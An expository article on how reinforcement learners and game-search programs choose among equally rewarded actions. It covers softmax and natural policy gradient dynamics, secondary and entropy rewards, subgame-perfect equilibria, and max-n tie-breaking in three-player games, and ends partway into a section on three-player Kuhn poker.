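# Equal terminal rewards in reinforcement learning: arbitrary equilibria and how secondary rewards choose among them

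## Terminal rewards, ties and equilibria

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to earn a numerical reward. In many applications the reward arrives once, at the end, and depends only on the outcome: 1 for a won game or a correct answer, and 0 for a lost game or a wrong answer. Such a reward distinguishes only winning from losing, so two moves that both win earn the program the same reward. Which one it learns to make then depends on something other than the objective, such as where training started, how the learning rule works, the order in which the code lists the moves, or luck.

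An arbitrary choice between equally rewarded actions is often harmless. A chess program loses nothing by checkmating with the queen when the rook would have worked as well. But sometimes another agent's reward depends on which winning move the program chooses, and the two may then settle into a stable pattern that is worse for both than another available to them. The process that determines which of several stable patterns agents learn or play is called equilibrium selection. One proposal is to add a second, smaller reward that breaks ties in the main reward, though it is harder than it looks to do this without disturbing the main objective.

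### A game with two winning moves

A toy game can introduce the standard vocabulary, which Murphy (2025) covers at length in *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent is the program that makes the decisions. It starts in a state, here the only position in the game, and picks one of three actions: left, centre or right. Left and centre win, and right loses. Each action ends the game, so an episode, or one complete run, lasts a single move. The terminal reward is what the agent receives at the end of the episode for how it ended, here 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

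A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses, often a probability for each action in each state. Let the agent play left with probability x, centre with probability y, and right the rest of the time. Its expected return, the total reward it would average over many episodes, is

x · 1 + y · 1 + (1 − x − y) · 0 = x + y.

The highest possible value is 1, and the agent reaches it whenever x + y = 1. An optimal policy can always play left, always play centre, or mix the two in any proportion, such as 93% left and 7% centre, but it never plays right. More generally, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proves that, for a single agent choosing once, a policy is optimal if and only if it puts all its probability on actions of the highest value.

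In longer games, discounting can break ties between equal terminal rewards. Many algorithms multiply a reward by a discount factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. In Murphy's example, with a factor of 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The discount factor therefore adds a preference for faster wins, even if the person who set the reward for a win at 1 did not care about speed. Two wins have equal value only if they take the same number of steps or the factor is exactly 1.

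### Exact ties, near-ties and too little data

The main reward is the reward that defines the objective. Two or more actions tie when they give the acting agent the same expected main reward, given how play continues. Ties can therefore depend on what other players do. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two players always receive the same reward. One of them can choose b, which gives 1 whatever the other does, or a, which gives 1 if the other plays c and 0 if the other plays d. Against a partner who always plays c, a and b tie. If the partner plays d by mistake one time in a hundred, the expected reward for a falls to 0.99 and the two actions no longer tie. Ties can also depend on the agent's own later play. A chess move that keeps a forced win ties with immediate mate only if the agent will find the rest of the win.

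A near-tie is a small but real difference, such as that between a move that wins 70% of the time and one that wins 69%, which amounts to about a hundred wins over ten thousand games. Programmers often treat near-ties as exact ties. The simulated agents in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) treat their best two actions as tied when the values differ by less than 0.1, and then draw an action by softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to *e* raised to its value. As written, the formula covers every action, not only the tied pair. In the toy game it would give left and centre about 42% each and right 15.5%, so the agent would regularly lose even though it assigns higher values to the winning moves.

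A learner may also face actions that it cannot yet tell apart. Suppose left-hand openings have won 70 of 100 practice games and right-hand openings 69 of 100. The true win rates could be equal, or ten points apart in either direction. If they really are 70% and 69%, it takes roughly 17,000 games with each opening for the gap to reach two standard errors. If they are equal, no number of games will separate them. Truong (2025), in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima*, studies this problem for a learner that must name a best option after trying out options with unknown average rewards. Most earlier work assumes that there is only one best option, and standard algorithms can waste trials trying to tell equally good options apart. Truong's algorithm avoids this waste, but it needs to know the number of best options beforehand, which nobody can tell a Go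 program in the middle of a game.

So an apparently arbitrary choice may reflect an exact tie or a noisy estimate of a real difference. Even when the tie is exact, the rule for breaking it can have odd effects. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives an example in which a player has two actions that always tie, and the tie-breaking rule alone determines whether the player's average behaviour ever settles.

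### A second agent

A second version of the toy game adds a partner, who earns 1 if the first agent, the chooser, plays left, and 0 if it plays centre or right. The chooser's rewards are unchanged, so its two winning moves still tie. The partner's reward therefore depends on a choice that the chooser has no reason to make one way or the other.

It gets worse if the partner can react. Let the partner move first and either join the game or stay out, with these payoffs:

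| What happens | Chooser earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Partner stays out | 0 | 0.5 |
| Partner joins, chooser plays left | 1 | 1 |
| Partner joins, chooser plays centre | 1 | 0 |
| Partner joins, chooser plays right | 0 | 0 |

If the chooser always wins and plays left with probability x, joining is worth x to the partner. A partner that knows x joins when it is above one half and stays out when it is below. A chooser whose policy has drifted to playing centre therefore never gets to play and earns 0. Its reward does not correct this, because every policy earns it 0 while the partner stays out.

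A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. "Join, left" is one, because the partner would drop from 1 to 0.5 by staying out and the chooser already has the maximum. "Stay out, centre" is another, because the partner would earn 0 by joining and the chooser gets 0 whatever it plans. Even "stay out, right" is an equilibrium. The chooser plans to lose the game, but this doesn't reduce its reward because its turn never comes.

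Requiring subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out that last case. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that remains one from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. "Stay out, right" fails this test because right is a blunder once the partner has joined. "Stay out, centre" passes because centre is a winning move. The requirement therefore excludes empty threats but does not break the tie. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) explain in *Multiagent Systems* that a game in which everyone sees every move can have several subgame-perfect equilibria when some player chooses between continuations that it values equally. The usual way to solve such games, working backwards from the final decisions, keeps the first of those continuations it finds.

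In a strict equilibrium, any agent that deviates alone does worse, so no agent is tied between actions. The game in the table has no strict equilibrium: even at "join, left", the chooser can switch to centre without losing anything. If the chooser's payoff for centre drops from 1 to 0.9, "join, left" becomes strict. It also becomes the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, because a chooser that gets to move will now play left and the partner can count on it. The chooser's predicted payoff was 0 or 1, depending on the equilibrium, and is now 1, because of a difference of 0.1 at a point that play might never have reached.

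Ties also occur in ordinary games. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that an equilibrium in which somebody randomises is never strict, since an agent has reason to mix only actions that are equally good for it. Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors have no strict equilibrium. A game can also have several equilibria without ties. Garrido-Merchán uses the example of two people who want to spend the evening together, one preferring the opera and the other football. Going to the opera together gives them rewards of 2 and 1, going to the football together gives them 1 and 2, and going to different places gives them nothing. Going to either event together is a strict equilibrium. A third equilibrium, in which each randomises, gives each an expected reward of only two thirds. A reward that only breaks ties has no effect at either strict equilibrium, so it cannot settle where they should go.

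### Two ways to use a secondary reward

A secondary reward is an extra reward meant to decide between actions that tie on the main reward. There are two natural ways to combine it with the main reward, and they are easy to confuse because they often give the same result.

Under a lexicographic order, the secondary reward matters only between options that are exactly equal on the main reward, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only when the first letters match. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) builds learning algorithms on this principle. In one of them, the agent estimates each action's value separately for each reward. It keeps only the actions with the highest estimated value on the main reward, narrows those to the best on the secondary reward, and picks at random among the remaining actions.

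The alternative is a weighted sum, which adds the secondary reward, multiplied by a small weight w, to the main reward. Suppose the secondary reward in the one-player toy game is 1 for left, 0 for centre and, by mistake, 10 for right. The lexicographic agent plays left because it discards right, a losing move, before comparing secondary rewards. The weighted totals are 1 + w for left, 1 for centre and 10w for right, so right scores highest when w is greater than 1/9. With w = 0.1, the totals are 1.1, 1 and 1, and the agent plays left. With w = 0.2, they are 1.2, 1 and 2, and the agent chooses right and loses.

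Despite that advantage, the lexicographic order handles near-ties poorly. Suppose centre always wins and left wins 99.9% of the time. The lexicographic agent must play centre, however much the secondary reward favours left, while the weighted agent with w = 0.1 plays left. Many designers would prefer the weighted agent's choice. In a game with any randomness, exact ties may be rare, and a strictly lexicographic secondary reward would then rarely affect the agent's choice.

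Learned values are also never exact, so Skalse and colleagues let the agent treat values within some tolerance as equal. Their proof that the algorithm finds the right policy requires a tolerance smaller than the smallest gap between action values, and they concede that in general this gap can't be known in advance. (Read literally, the condition excludes exact ties, where the gap is zero, so it presumably applies only to nonzero gaps.) For an arbitrary tolerance they prove a weaker guarantee, that in the long run the loss on the main reward is at most the tolerance divided by one minus the discount factor. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, that bound is 1, which guarantees nothing in a game where the total reward is 0 or 1. They still expect good behaviour when the tolerance is small.

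Skalse and colleagues also argue that there is generally no straightforward way to express a lexicographic order as a single reward without sometimes giving the agent an incentive to prioritize the lesser objective. The toy game is an exception, because any positive weight below 1/9 works. In other games, how small the weight must be depends on the gaps between better and worse actions.

### Entropy and relative entropy

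Two quantities often act as the secondary reward, sometimes unintentionally. One is entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. It equals the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. In the toy game, always playing left has entropy 0, playing left 90% of the time and centre 10% has entropy 0.33, and playing each half the time has entropy 0.69.

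Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a policy p is from another policy q. It is the logarithm of the ratio of p's probability to q's, averaged over the actions p takes. If q plays left 80% of the time and centre and right 10% each, the divergence from q is 0.22 for always playing left, 0.57 for the coin toss and 2.30 for always playing centre.

Adding w times the entropy to the main reward makes the best policy a softmax over the action values divided by w, as Garrido-Merchán shows. This policy gives the winning moves equal probability, so the entropy term picks one point from the line of optimal policies. It also keeps some probability on the losing move: 15.5% at w = 1 and about 0.002% at w = 0.1. Relative entropy is subtracted from the reward, which penalises the learner for departing from a reference policy that is fixed or changes slowly. Among the policies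 that always win, the one closest to the reference policy q plays left eight times in nine and centre once. This policy, called the information projection of q onto the winning policies, is q with the losing move removed and the other probabilities scaled up to sum to one.

### Kinds of evidence

Proofs about learning rules can establish which of several tied policies a learner approaches, but real training rarely meets all their assumptions. Economic models can show that an arbitrarily small second motive changes what rational players would do, but not that a trained program behaves like those players. In small games whose equilibria are all known, researchers can check directly which one a program reaches. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) reports that in one such game, a program playing against itself ended up at whichever equilibrium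 the experimenters had chosen as its reference policy, with an average error of 0.007 in the policy's coordinates. Its median exploitability, the amount that a best-responding opponent could gain against it, was 0.00005. Experiments with artificial agents in simple worlds don't need an exact solution and can vary one cause at a time, but their results may depend on the worlds chosen. Go and chess programs show what happens at full scale when several moves win, but in most positions the program's own estimate is the only evidence that the moves are equally good. For language models trained on correct answers, the tie is often exact by construction, since the grader gives a reward of 1 for every correct answer however the model reached it. It is hard to work out which of the many ingredients of training determined which of the tied policies the model learned.

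## What theory says about one learner with equally good actions

In the one-player toy game, left and centre win and right loses. Suppose an untrained agent plays left 50% of the time, centre 30% and right 20%. Under any sensible learning rule, the agent will learn to stop playing right, but standard rules lead to quite different splits between left and centre.

### Softmax policy gradient

Policy gradient methods change a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. In the softmax version, each action a has one parameter θₐ, called its logit, and the agent plays a with probability pₐ = exp(θₐ)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(θ) over all actions. In this example, the starting logits are the logarithms of the starting probabilities, so Z begins at 1. The agent is also assumed to know the three rewards exactly, so its updates involve no randomness.

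Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, show that the gradient for a problem with a single state moves each logit at the rate

dθₐ/dt = pₐ · (rₐ − r̄),

where rₐ is the action's reward and r̄ is the policy's current expected reward. At the start r̄ is 0.8. Left's logit therefore rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and centre's at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, while right's falls at 0.16. Left and centre earn the same reward, but left gains more because the agent already plays it more often.

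Number the actions 1 for left, 2 for centre and 3 for right, and let q be the probability of playing right, which is also the probability of losing. Then r̄ = 1 − q, and the two winning logits rise at rates p₁q and p₂q. By the chain rule,

d/dt exp(−θ₁) = −exp(−θ₁) · p₁q = −q/Z,

because exp(−θ₁) · p₁ is just 1/Z. The same calculation for centre also gives −q/Z. The two quantities fall in step, so exp(−θ₂) − exp(−θ₁) never changes. It starts at 1/0.3 − 1/0.5 = 4/3 and stays there.

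This determines the final policy. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2021) proves that the expected reward converges to its maximum, with or without ties, as long as the updates in each state do not fade too quickly. The probability of losing must therefore fall to zero. The three rates of change add up to zero, so the sum of the logits is fixed. If both winning logits stayed below some ceiling, right's logit could not fall for ever, and the probability of losing would stay above some minimum. At least one winning logit must therefore grow without limit. Left's is always the larger of the two, so exp(−θ₁) goes to 0 and exp(−θ₂) goes to 4/3. Centre's logit rises from −1.20 towards −0.29, while left's keeps rising and left's probability approaches 1.

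The same argument works for any number of tied best actions. Whichever starts ahead takes everything, and only an exactly equal start stays equal.

It takes a long time, though. Write u for exp(−θ₁), which is small late in training. Centre's share is then about 3u/4. Since the logits have a fixed sum, the product of the three exponentials stays at 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, so exp(θ₃) is about 0.04u. With Z close to 1/u, the failure rate q is about 0.04u², and u itself falls at the rate q/Z, or about 0.04u³. Solving that equation gives u² ≈ 1/(0.08t), and hence

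failure rate ≈ 1/(2t), and centre's share ≈ 2.65/√t.

The exact solution of the equations agrees:

| Training time t | Left | Centre | 2.65/√t | Right | 1/(2t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | – | 20% | – |
| 100 | 81.2% | 18.2% | 26.5% | 0.62% | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 97.4% | 2.57% | 2.65% | 0.0052% | 0.0050% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 0.264% | 0.265% | 0.00005% | 0.00005% |

Here t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, so t = 10,000 means 25,000 updates at the learning rate of 2/5 that Mei and colleagues use in their proofs. With steps of that size, the conserved difference is nearly constant, changing by about half a percent over the whole run.

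An agent can thus be almost perfect at its task long before it has settled on one winning move. The delay is much longer when the initial lead is smaller. If the agent starts with 41% on left, 39% on centre and 20% on right, then at t = 10,000 it loses less than one game in ten thousand, but it still plays left about 68% of the time and centre about 32%. Centre's share does not drop to 1% until t is nearly 80 million, compared with about 70,000 from the original start. The learning rule does not preserve mixtures, but someone who inspected this agent after a normal training run would see a mixed policy and might reasonably conclude that it does.

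Nearly equal rewards can behave much like equal ones for a while. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 in which the agent begins by choosing the worst action 94% of the time. If it initially chooses the best action 5% of the time and the second-best 1%, it is close to optimal after 100 updates. If those two percentages are swapped, it first drifts towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. The agent does eventually favour the best action, but if training stopped early, it would keep the preference that its starting point gave it.

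### Three other learning rules

Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change, rather than how much the logits change. This removes the factor pₐ from each logit's update, so an action no longer gets a larger update just because it is played often. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) expresses the resulting rule in terms of an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. With a learning rate η, each update multiplies an action's probability by the exponential of η times its advantage (up to a constant that depends on the discount factor) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

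Left and centre always have the same advantage in the toy game, so each natural policy gradient update multiplies their probabilities by the same number and their ratio stays at 5 to 3. As right's probability falls towards zero, left's approaches 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and centre's approaches 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. This limit is the information projection of the starting policy onto the winning policies. Convergence is fast because right's probability relative to left's shrinks as exp(−t). At t = 10 the failure rate is about 0.001%, which ordinary softmax policy gradient reaches only after t = 40,000. These results assume exact gradients. With sampled actions and a fixed learning rate, natural policy gradient can converge to a single action by chance, even a bad one, as *Small steps no more* (2025) notes.

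An entropy bonus with weight τ removes the influence of the starting point. The optimal policy is then a softmax of the rewards divided by τ, which gives left and centre equal probability. Mei and colleagues prove that, for a fixed τ, the distance from this optimum falls exponentially with training time, and that without the bonus no fixed learning rate up to 1 can make training converge faster than 1/t.

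Exponential convergence can still be slow when τ is small. Once the agent has almost stopped playing right, the logarithm of the ratio between left and centre shrinks at the rate 2τp₁p₂, which is about τ/2 near an even split. With τ = 0.001, shrinking that logarithm by a factor of e takes 2,000 units of training time. A designer who chooses a tiny bonus to avoid disturbing the main reward must therefore train for much longer than 1/τ before the bonus takes effect.

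Mei and colleagues also suggest using the bonus for a while and then switching it off to remove the bias it introduces. This would work badly as a tie-breaker because the bonus shrinks left's lead over centre but never eliminates or reverses it. Once the bonus is gone, ordinary policy gradient starts moving probability to left again, however slowly.

Q-learning stores an estimate of each action's value instead of a probability, and its greedy version always plays the action with the highest estimate. If all three estimates start at 0 and the code breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, left, the agent plays left, wins, raises left's estimate above 0 and never tries anything else. If the code listed centre first, the agent would always play centre. If the estimates start at 2 instead, a common trick to encourage exploration, each one falls when the agent tries that action, so the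 agent soon drops right and alternates between left and centre. If the winning moves won only 80% of the time, a run of bad luck could push one estimate below the other and switch the agent's choice, even though both moves are equally good.

| Learning rule | Left | Centre | Right | What decides between left and centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax policy gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | Which of them starts ahead |
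| Natural policy gradient | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | Their starting ratio |
| Entropy bonus, as τ shrinks to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | The bonus |
| Greedy Q-learning, estimates starting at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | The order of the list |

The objective is the same in the first, second and fourth rows of the table, and in the third it differs by an amount that goes to zero. The table doesn't cover every learner. For example, a policy gradient learner can adjust the probabilities directly instead of logits. In the toy game, it splits the 20% probability of moving right equally between the two winning moves, which end at 0.6 and 0.4. This preserves the difference between their probabilities, whereas natural policy gradient preserves the ratio. Laroche and Tachet des Combes prove that learners of this kind reach the maximum expected reward in finite time.

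### More than one state

When a game lasts several moves, two actions often tie only if the agent plays well afterwards, and an agent in the middle of training doesn't. The argument about ratios then fails, because natural policy gradient changes each action's probability according to its advantage under the current policy, and two actions that tie for a fully trained agent can have different advantages earlier in training.

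Müller and Cayci nevertheless identify where the process ends. They study its idealised form with infinitely small steps, assuming that there are finitely many states, that the agent can reach all of them, and that the starting policy gives every action some probability. They prove that when there are several optimal policies, the process converges to the one with the smallest divergence from the starting policy, so the result is again a projection of the start. This divergence takes the whole game into account because it adds up the relative entropy in each state, weighted by how often that optimal policy visits the state.

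A two-move game shows the difference. The agent first plays either a safe move, after which both second moves win, or a sharp move, after which one wins and the other loses. With correct play, both first moves lead to a win in two moves, so they have equal value even with discounting. The untrained agent chooses each available move with equal probability.

Natural policy gradient favours the safe move until the agent has learned the right follow-up to the sharp one, because the untrained agent wins every time after the safe move and only half the time after the sharp move. The probability of a wrong follow-up at time t is 1/(1 + exp(t)), which integrates to ln 2 over all of training. With a discount factor close to 1, the ratio of safe to sharp therefore grows by a factor of exp(ln 2) = 2, and the agent ends up playing safe two thirds of the time. Rescaling the starting probabilities within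 each state would instead leave the first choice at 50–50. The projection also gives two thirds, because an optimal policy that plays sharp has to raise the correct follow-up from 50% to 100%, which adds ln 2 of relative entropy each time it plays sharp.

Ordinary softmax policy gradient goes further and abandons the sharp move altogether. Let g be the sharp move's logit minus the safe move's, and h the correct follow-up's logit minus the wrong one's. Dividing one gradient by the other gives

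(1 + exp(g)) dg = −(1 + exp(−h)) dh,

so g + exp(g) + h − exp(−h) stays constant. As the agent perfects its follow-up, h grows without limit, and g has to fall without limit to compensate. This happens from any start. An agent that begins by playing sharp 90% of the time eventually gives it up, though its share falls below one half only at a training time of roughly 8,000, when the wrong follow-up has a probability of about 0.01%. Under natural policy gradient, the same agent would end with about 82% on the sharp move. The rule in the table, that the action which starts ahead wins, thus fails as soon as one of the tied actions is harder to learn to exploit.

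This implicit pull towards the starting policy works like an explicit penalty. Müller and Cayci show that, at training time t, the idealised natural policy gradient has reached exactly the policy that maximises the expected reward minus 1/t times the divergence from the starting policy. Training for longer therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty. If the starting policy gives every action equal probability, the penalty amounts to an entropy bonus, so the two rules would agree in the one-move game if the agent started that way.

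Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, study a more realistic learner. In an actor-critic method, one part of the program, the critic, estimates action values from experience, and another, the actor, uses the estimates to improve the policy. Their agent starts with an even policy and learns from one continuous run, with no resets, entropy bonus or forced exploration. When each state has its own parameters, its actor follows the natural policy gradient rule. They compare it with the optimal policy of maximum entropy, which in every state divides its play evenly among the best actions. With high probability, the relative entropy between that policy and the agent's never exceeds

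ln k + 1/(1 − γ)²

during training, where k is the number of actions and γ the discount factor.

This bound is weaker than the title suggests. In a state with three actions, two of them best, the bound allows the probability of one of the best actions to fall to about 0.4% with a discount factor of 0, and below 10⁻⁸⁸ with a factor of 0.9. The theorem therefore keeps either action from disappearing but barely constrains how evenly the agent divides its play between them. Müller and Cayci describe the bound as growing with the number of iterations, apparently because they use k for iterations, but in the original k counts actions, so the bound stays fixed. An even division shouldn't be expected in general, since an even start in the safe-or-sharp game leads to a ratio of 2 to 1.

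### Proofs that exclude ties

Ties also complicate proofs that a learner reaches an optimal policy, especially proofs about how fast it does so. Mei and colleagues present their speed result for exact gradients mostly for the case of a single best action. They say that extending it to several takes a little extra work, replacing the best action's probability with the total probability of all the best actions. They do this for one key inequality, then return to a single best action for the remaining proofs about one-state problems. Laroche and Tachet des Combes are not convinced that the rest of the argument extends to several best actions. Their own speed result for softmax policies requires a unique optimal policy because the proof relies on the gap between the best action and the next, which is not well defined when several actions are best and all the values are still changing. The failure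 rate in the toy game does fall like 1/(2t), so the game is consistent with the faster rate. The doubt concerns the general proof, particularly with many states.

The theory of learners that have to find out the rewards by trying actions makes the stronger assumption that no two actions, best or not, have the same average reward. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that the sampled version of softmax policy gradient finds the best action in a one-state problem if the learning rate is fixed and small enough. *Small steps no more* extends convergence to any fixed learning rate. Both papers use the assumption to show that the policy ends up on a single action.

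*Small steps no more* leaves open whether this assumption can be removed, but conjectures that the algorithm works without it. Its evidence is that, with exact gradients, the starting points from which the policy approaches a mixture have measure zero, so a randomly chosen start would almost never be one of them. In the toy game, too, the policy approaches a mixture only if left and centre start exactly equal. These results support the conjecture that the sampled learner ends on one action, but they don't show which one. With exact gradients, it is the action that starts ahead, but with sampling, early luck can put the other one ahead.

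More recently, Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025) let actions share parameters in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, which is a step towards neural networks. They still assume that all average rewards differ and, again, believe that their results would hold without this assumption. Sharing parameters also undermines the calculation behind the toy game's result, because that calculation needs each action's logit to move independently. In two of their examples, the choice of shared parameters can trap the learner on a worse action even with exact gradients and no ties, so it could plausibly affect the choice between tied actions as well.

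*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) shows that, with a small learning rate, the learner's regret (the total reward it loses compared with always playing the best action) grows at most logarithmically with time. This result requires a unique best action but allows ties among the worse ones. The paper's convergence theorem for arbitrary fixed learning rates still excludes all ties.

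So none of these proofs for sampled learners covers two equally good best actions. Jia and Ouyang's regret theorem holds only for learning rates up to a limit, which is proportional to the gap between the best action and its closest competitor, after an adjustment for noise and the number of actions. In the toy game that gap is zero, so the theorem applies to no learning rate.

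## Why a tie for one player can decide what the others get

Whether one player's tie matters to the other players depends on how their rewards relate to that player's.

### Two players with opposite interests

In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, whatever one player gains the other loses. Two moves that are worth the same to one player are therefore worth the same to the opponent.

For the same reason, every equilibrium of such a game has the same value. Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected reward when the players use policies x and y, so that the second player's is −u(x, y). Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. The first player cannot gain by leaving x for x′, so u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y). The second player wants u to be low and cannot gain by leaving y′ for y, so u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′). Together these give u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y′). Swapping the two equilibria gives the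 opposite inequality, so the two values are equal. The policies x′ and y also form an equilibrium, so the players don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play.

The choice between tied moves can still matter against an opponent who makes mistakes. *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Sturtevant and Bowling, 2006) describes a game in which the checkers program Chinook had proved that a line of play was a draw, while people thought Chinook was winning. Chinook then made a move that led to an obvious draw, which looked like a bug. The move made no difference to the result against a perfect opponent, but Chinook had no way to pick the drawn line in which its opponent was most likely to make a mistake.

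### A tie that matters to the other players

These guarantees disappear when there are three players, or when two players' rewards don't sum to a constant. Sturtevant and Bowling use a small game tree in which Player 1 moves to one of three nodes and Player 2 then picks one of two outcomes. Player 3 has no decisions to make. Each outcome lists the rewards of Players 1, 2 and 3 in that order:

| Node | Left outcome | Right outcome | Player 2 picks |
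|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | (1, 3, 5) | (6, 1, 3) | Left, for 3 instead of 1 |
| (b) | (6, 4, 0) | (3, 5, 2) | Right, for 5 instead of 4 |
| (c) | (6, 4, 0) | (1, 4, 5) | Either, for 4 |

Player 1 can count on 1 at (a) and 3 at (b). At (c) it gets 6 or 1, and Player 2 has no reason to prefer either. Let q be the probability that Player 2 picks left there, which is the good outcome for Player 1. Going to (c) is then worth

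6q + 1 · (1 − q) = 1 + 5q

to Player 1, which is at least 3 when q is at least 0.4. Below that, Player 1 does better with the sure 3 at (b).

| q | Player 1 goes to | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (c) | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | (c) | 4.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | (b) or (c) | 3 | 5 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| Below 0.4 | (b) | 3 | 5 | 2 |

There is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for every value of q between 0 and 1. If q is above 0.4, Player 2 gets 4, and its choice only shifts reward between the other two players. If q is below 0.4, Player 2 gets 5. So although Player 2 is indifferent once play reaches (c), it would rather be known in advance to break the tie against Player 1.

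A player who is indifferent between two moves loses nothing by carrying out a threat to choose one of them, so subgame perfection does not exclude such threats. Tranaes (1992), in *Path Perfectness in Games of Perfect Information*, proposed narrowing the set of equilibria by requiring players to use any credible threats and promises they have. He proved that every finite game of perfect information has an equilibrium that meets this requirement. In the tree, Player 2 would have to threaten to go right, and Player 1 would settle for 3.

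A reinforcement learner would not find this threat by following its reward. While Player 1's policy stays fixed, changing q does not affect Player 2's expected reward, so Player 2 has no incentive to raise or lower it. Player 2 gains the extra point only after Player 1 reacts to the change.

Changing the rewards very slightly to remove the tie does not help either. If left at (c) gives Player 2 a tiny amount more than 4, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium gives Player 1 a reward of 6. If right gives the tiny amount more instead, Player 1 gets 3. This difference of 3 remains however small the change is. Megiddo (2023), in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, objects to small perturbations in general because they hardly change the tied player's own rewards, but the other players react to the choice, and their reactions can greatly reduce what the tied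 player gets. Here, a tiny bonus for helping Player 1 leaves Player 2 with about 4, whereas a tiny bonus for the opposite choice would have given it 5.

The meaning of "helping" is also unclear. Megiddo calls a choice friendly to a player if it is the best for that player among the moves that are best for the chooser. Left at (c) is friendly to Player 1 but takes 5 away from Player 3.

Player 3 never chooses anything, so removing it leaves a two-player game with the same threshold of 0.4, though the rewards no longer sum to a constant. Conversely, adding a bystander who receives minus the sum of the other two rewards turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. Any problem that ties cause in a two-player game can therefore also occur in a three-player zero-sum game.

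### How search programs handle the tie

*An Algorithmic Solution of N-Person Games* (Luckhardt and Irani, 1986) proposed max-n, the standard way for a program to search such trees. Max-n works backwards from the outcomes. At each node, it takes the outcome with the highest reward for the player to move and passes that outcome's whole list of rewards up to the node above. The list that reaches the root is the predicted result.

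Luckhardt and Irani prove that max-n finds an equilibrium. They remark that when moves tie, each choice leads to an equilibrium, "so it does not matter which move is selected". They are right that each choice leads to an equilibrium, but their conclusion holds only if any equilibrium will do. In the tree above, Player 1's reward depends on which of the tied moves is selected.

Programs traditionally keep the leftmost of the tied outcomes, because this lets them skip more of the tree. Max-n then passes (6, 4, 0) up from (c), and Player 1 goes there. If the two outcomes at (c) had been listed in the opposite order, max-n would have passed (1, 4, 5) up, and Player 1 would have gone to (b). The order of the tied outcomes decides what all three players get, whereas for the greedy Q-learner in the toy game, order only decided which winning move to play. Luckhardt and Irani also mention a variant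 that averages the tied rewards. At (c) this gives (3.5, 4, 2.5), the same as q = 0.5, so Player 1 again goes to (c).

The prediction can also fail when the players' programs break ties differently. If Player 1's program breaks ties to the left and Player 2's breaks them to the right, Player 1 goes to (c) expecting 6 and gets 1. Each player follows a policy from some equilibrium, but the combination is not an equilibrium, because Player 1 would have done better at (b). Sturtevant (2013), in *Lecture 8*, gives a similar tree and warns that equilibria produced by different tie-breaking rules cannot be mixed.

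Sturtevant and Bowling's remedy, soft-max-n, passes a set of outcomes up the tree instead of a single one. At each node, the program discards a move only if the worst outcome in some other move's set is better for the player to move than the best outcome in this move's set. It then merges the sets that remain. In the example, (a) and (b) each pass up one outcome, while (c) passes up both (6, 4, 0) and (1, 4, 5). Player 1 can discard (a), because it gives 1 and (b) gives 3. Player 1 can't discard (b) or (c), because (c) might give 6 or 1.

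The algorithm does not specify how to make this last decision. Sturtevant and Bowling choose the set with the highest average, which favours (c) by 3.5 to 3, although they concede there is no reason to think the outcomes in a set are equally likely. A cautious player would compare the worst cases and choose (b).

They prove that the sets contain the value of every equilibrium in which no player randomises, though the sets may also contain other outcomes. In the tree, one of these is (1, 4, 5), which no equilibrium produces but which occurs when Player 1 guesses wrong about how the tie will be broken. Knowing that this outcome is possible is useful for a program facing unknown opponents.

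A more detailed model of opponents' preferences may avoid ties, but it is also more likely to be wrong. In matches at the card game Spades, Sturtevant and Bowling found that a vague model with many ties did better than a precise but mistaken one.

### Moving chips between opponents

Three-player Kuhn poker, a simple form of poker, has the same feature, though an invented tree may exaggerate how often this happens. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card from a deck of four. Players may then bet one more chip, and the highest card among those who haven't folded wins. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) worked out a large family of equilibria for this game in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*.

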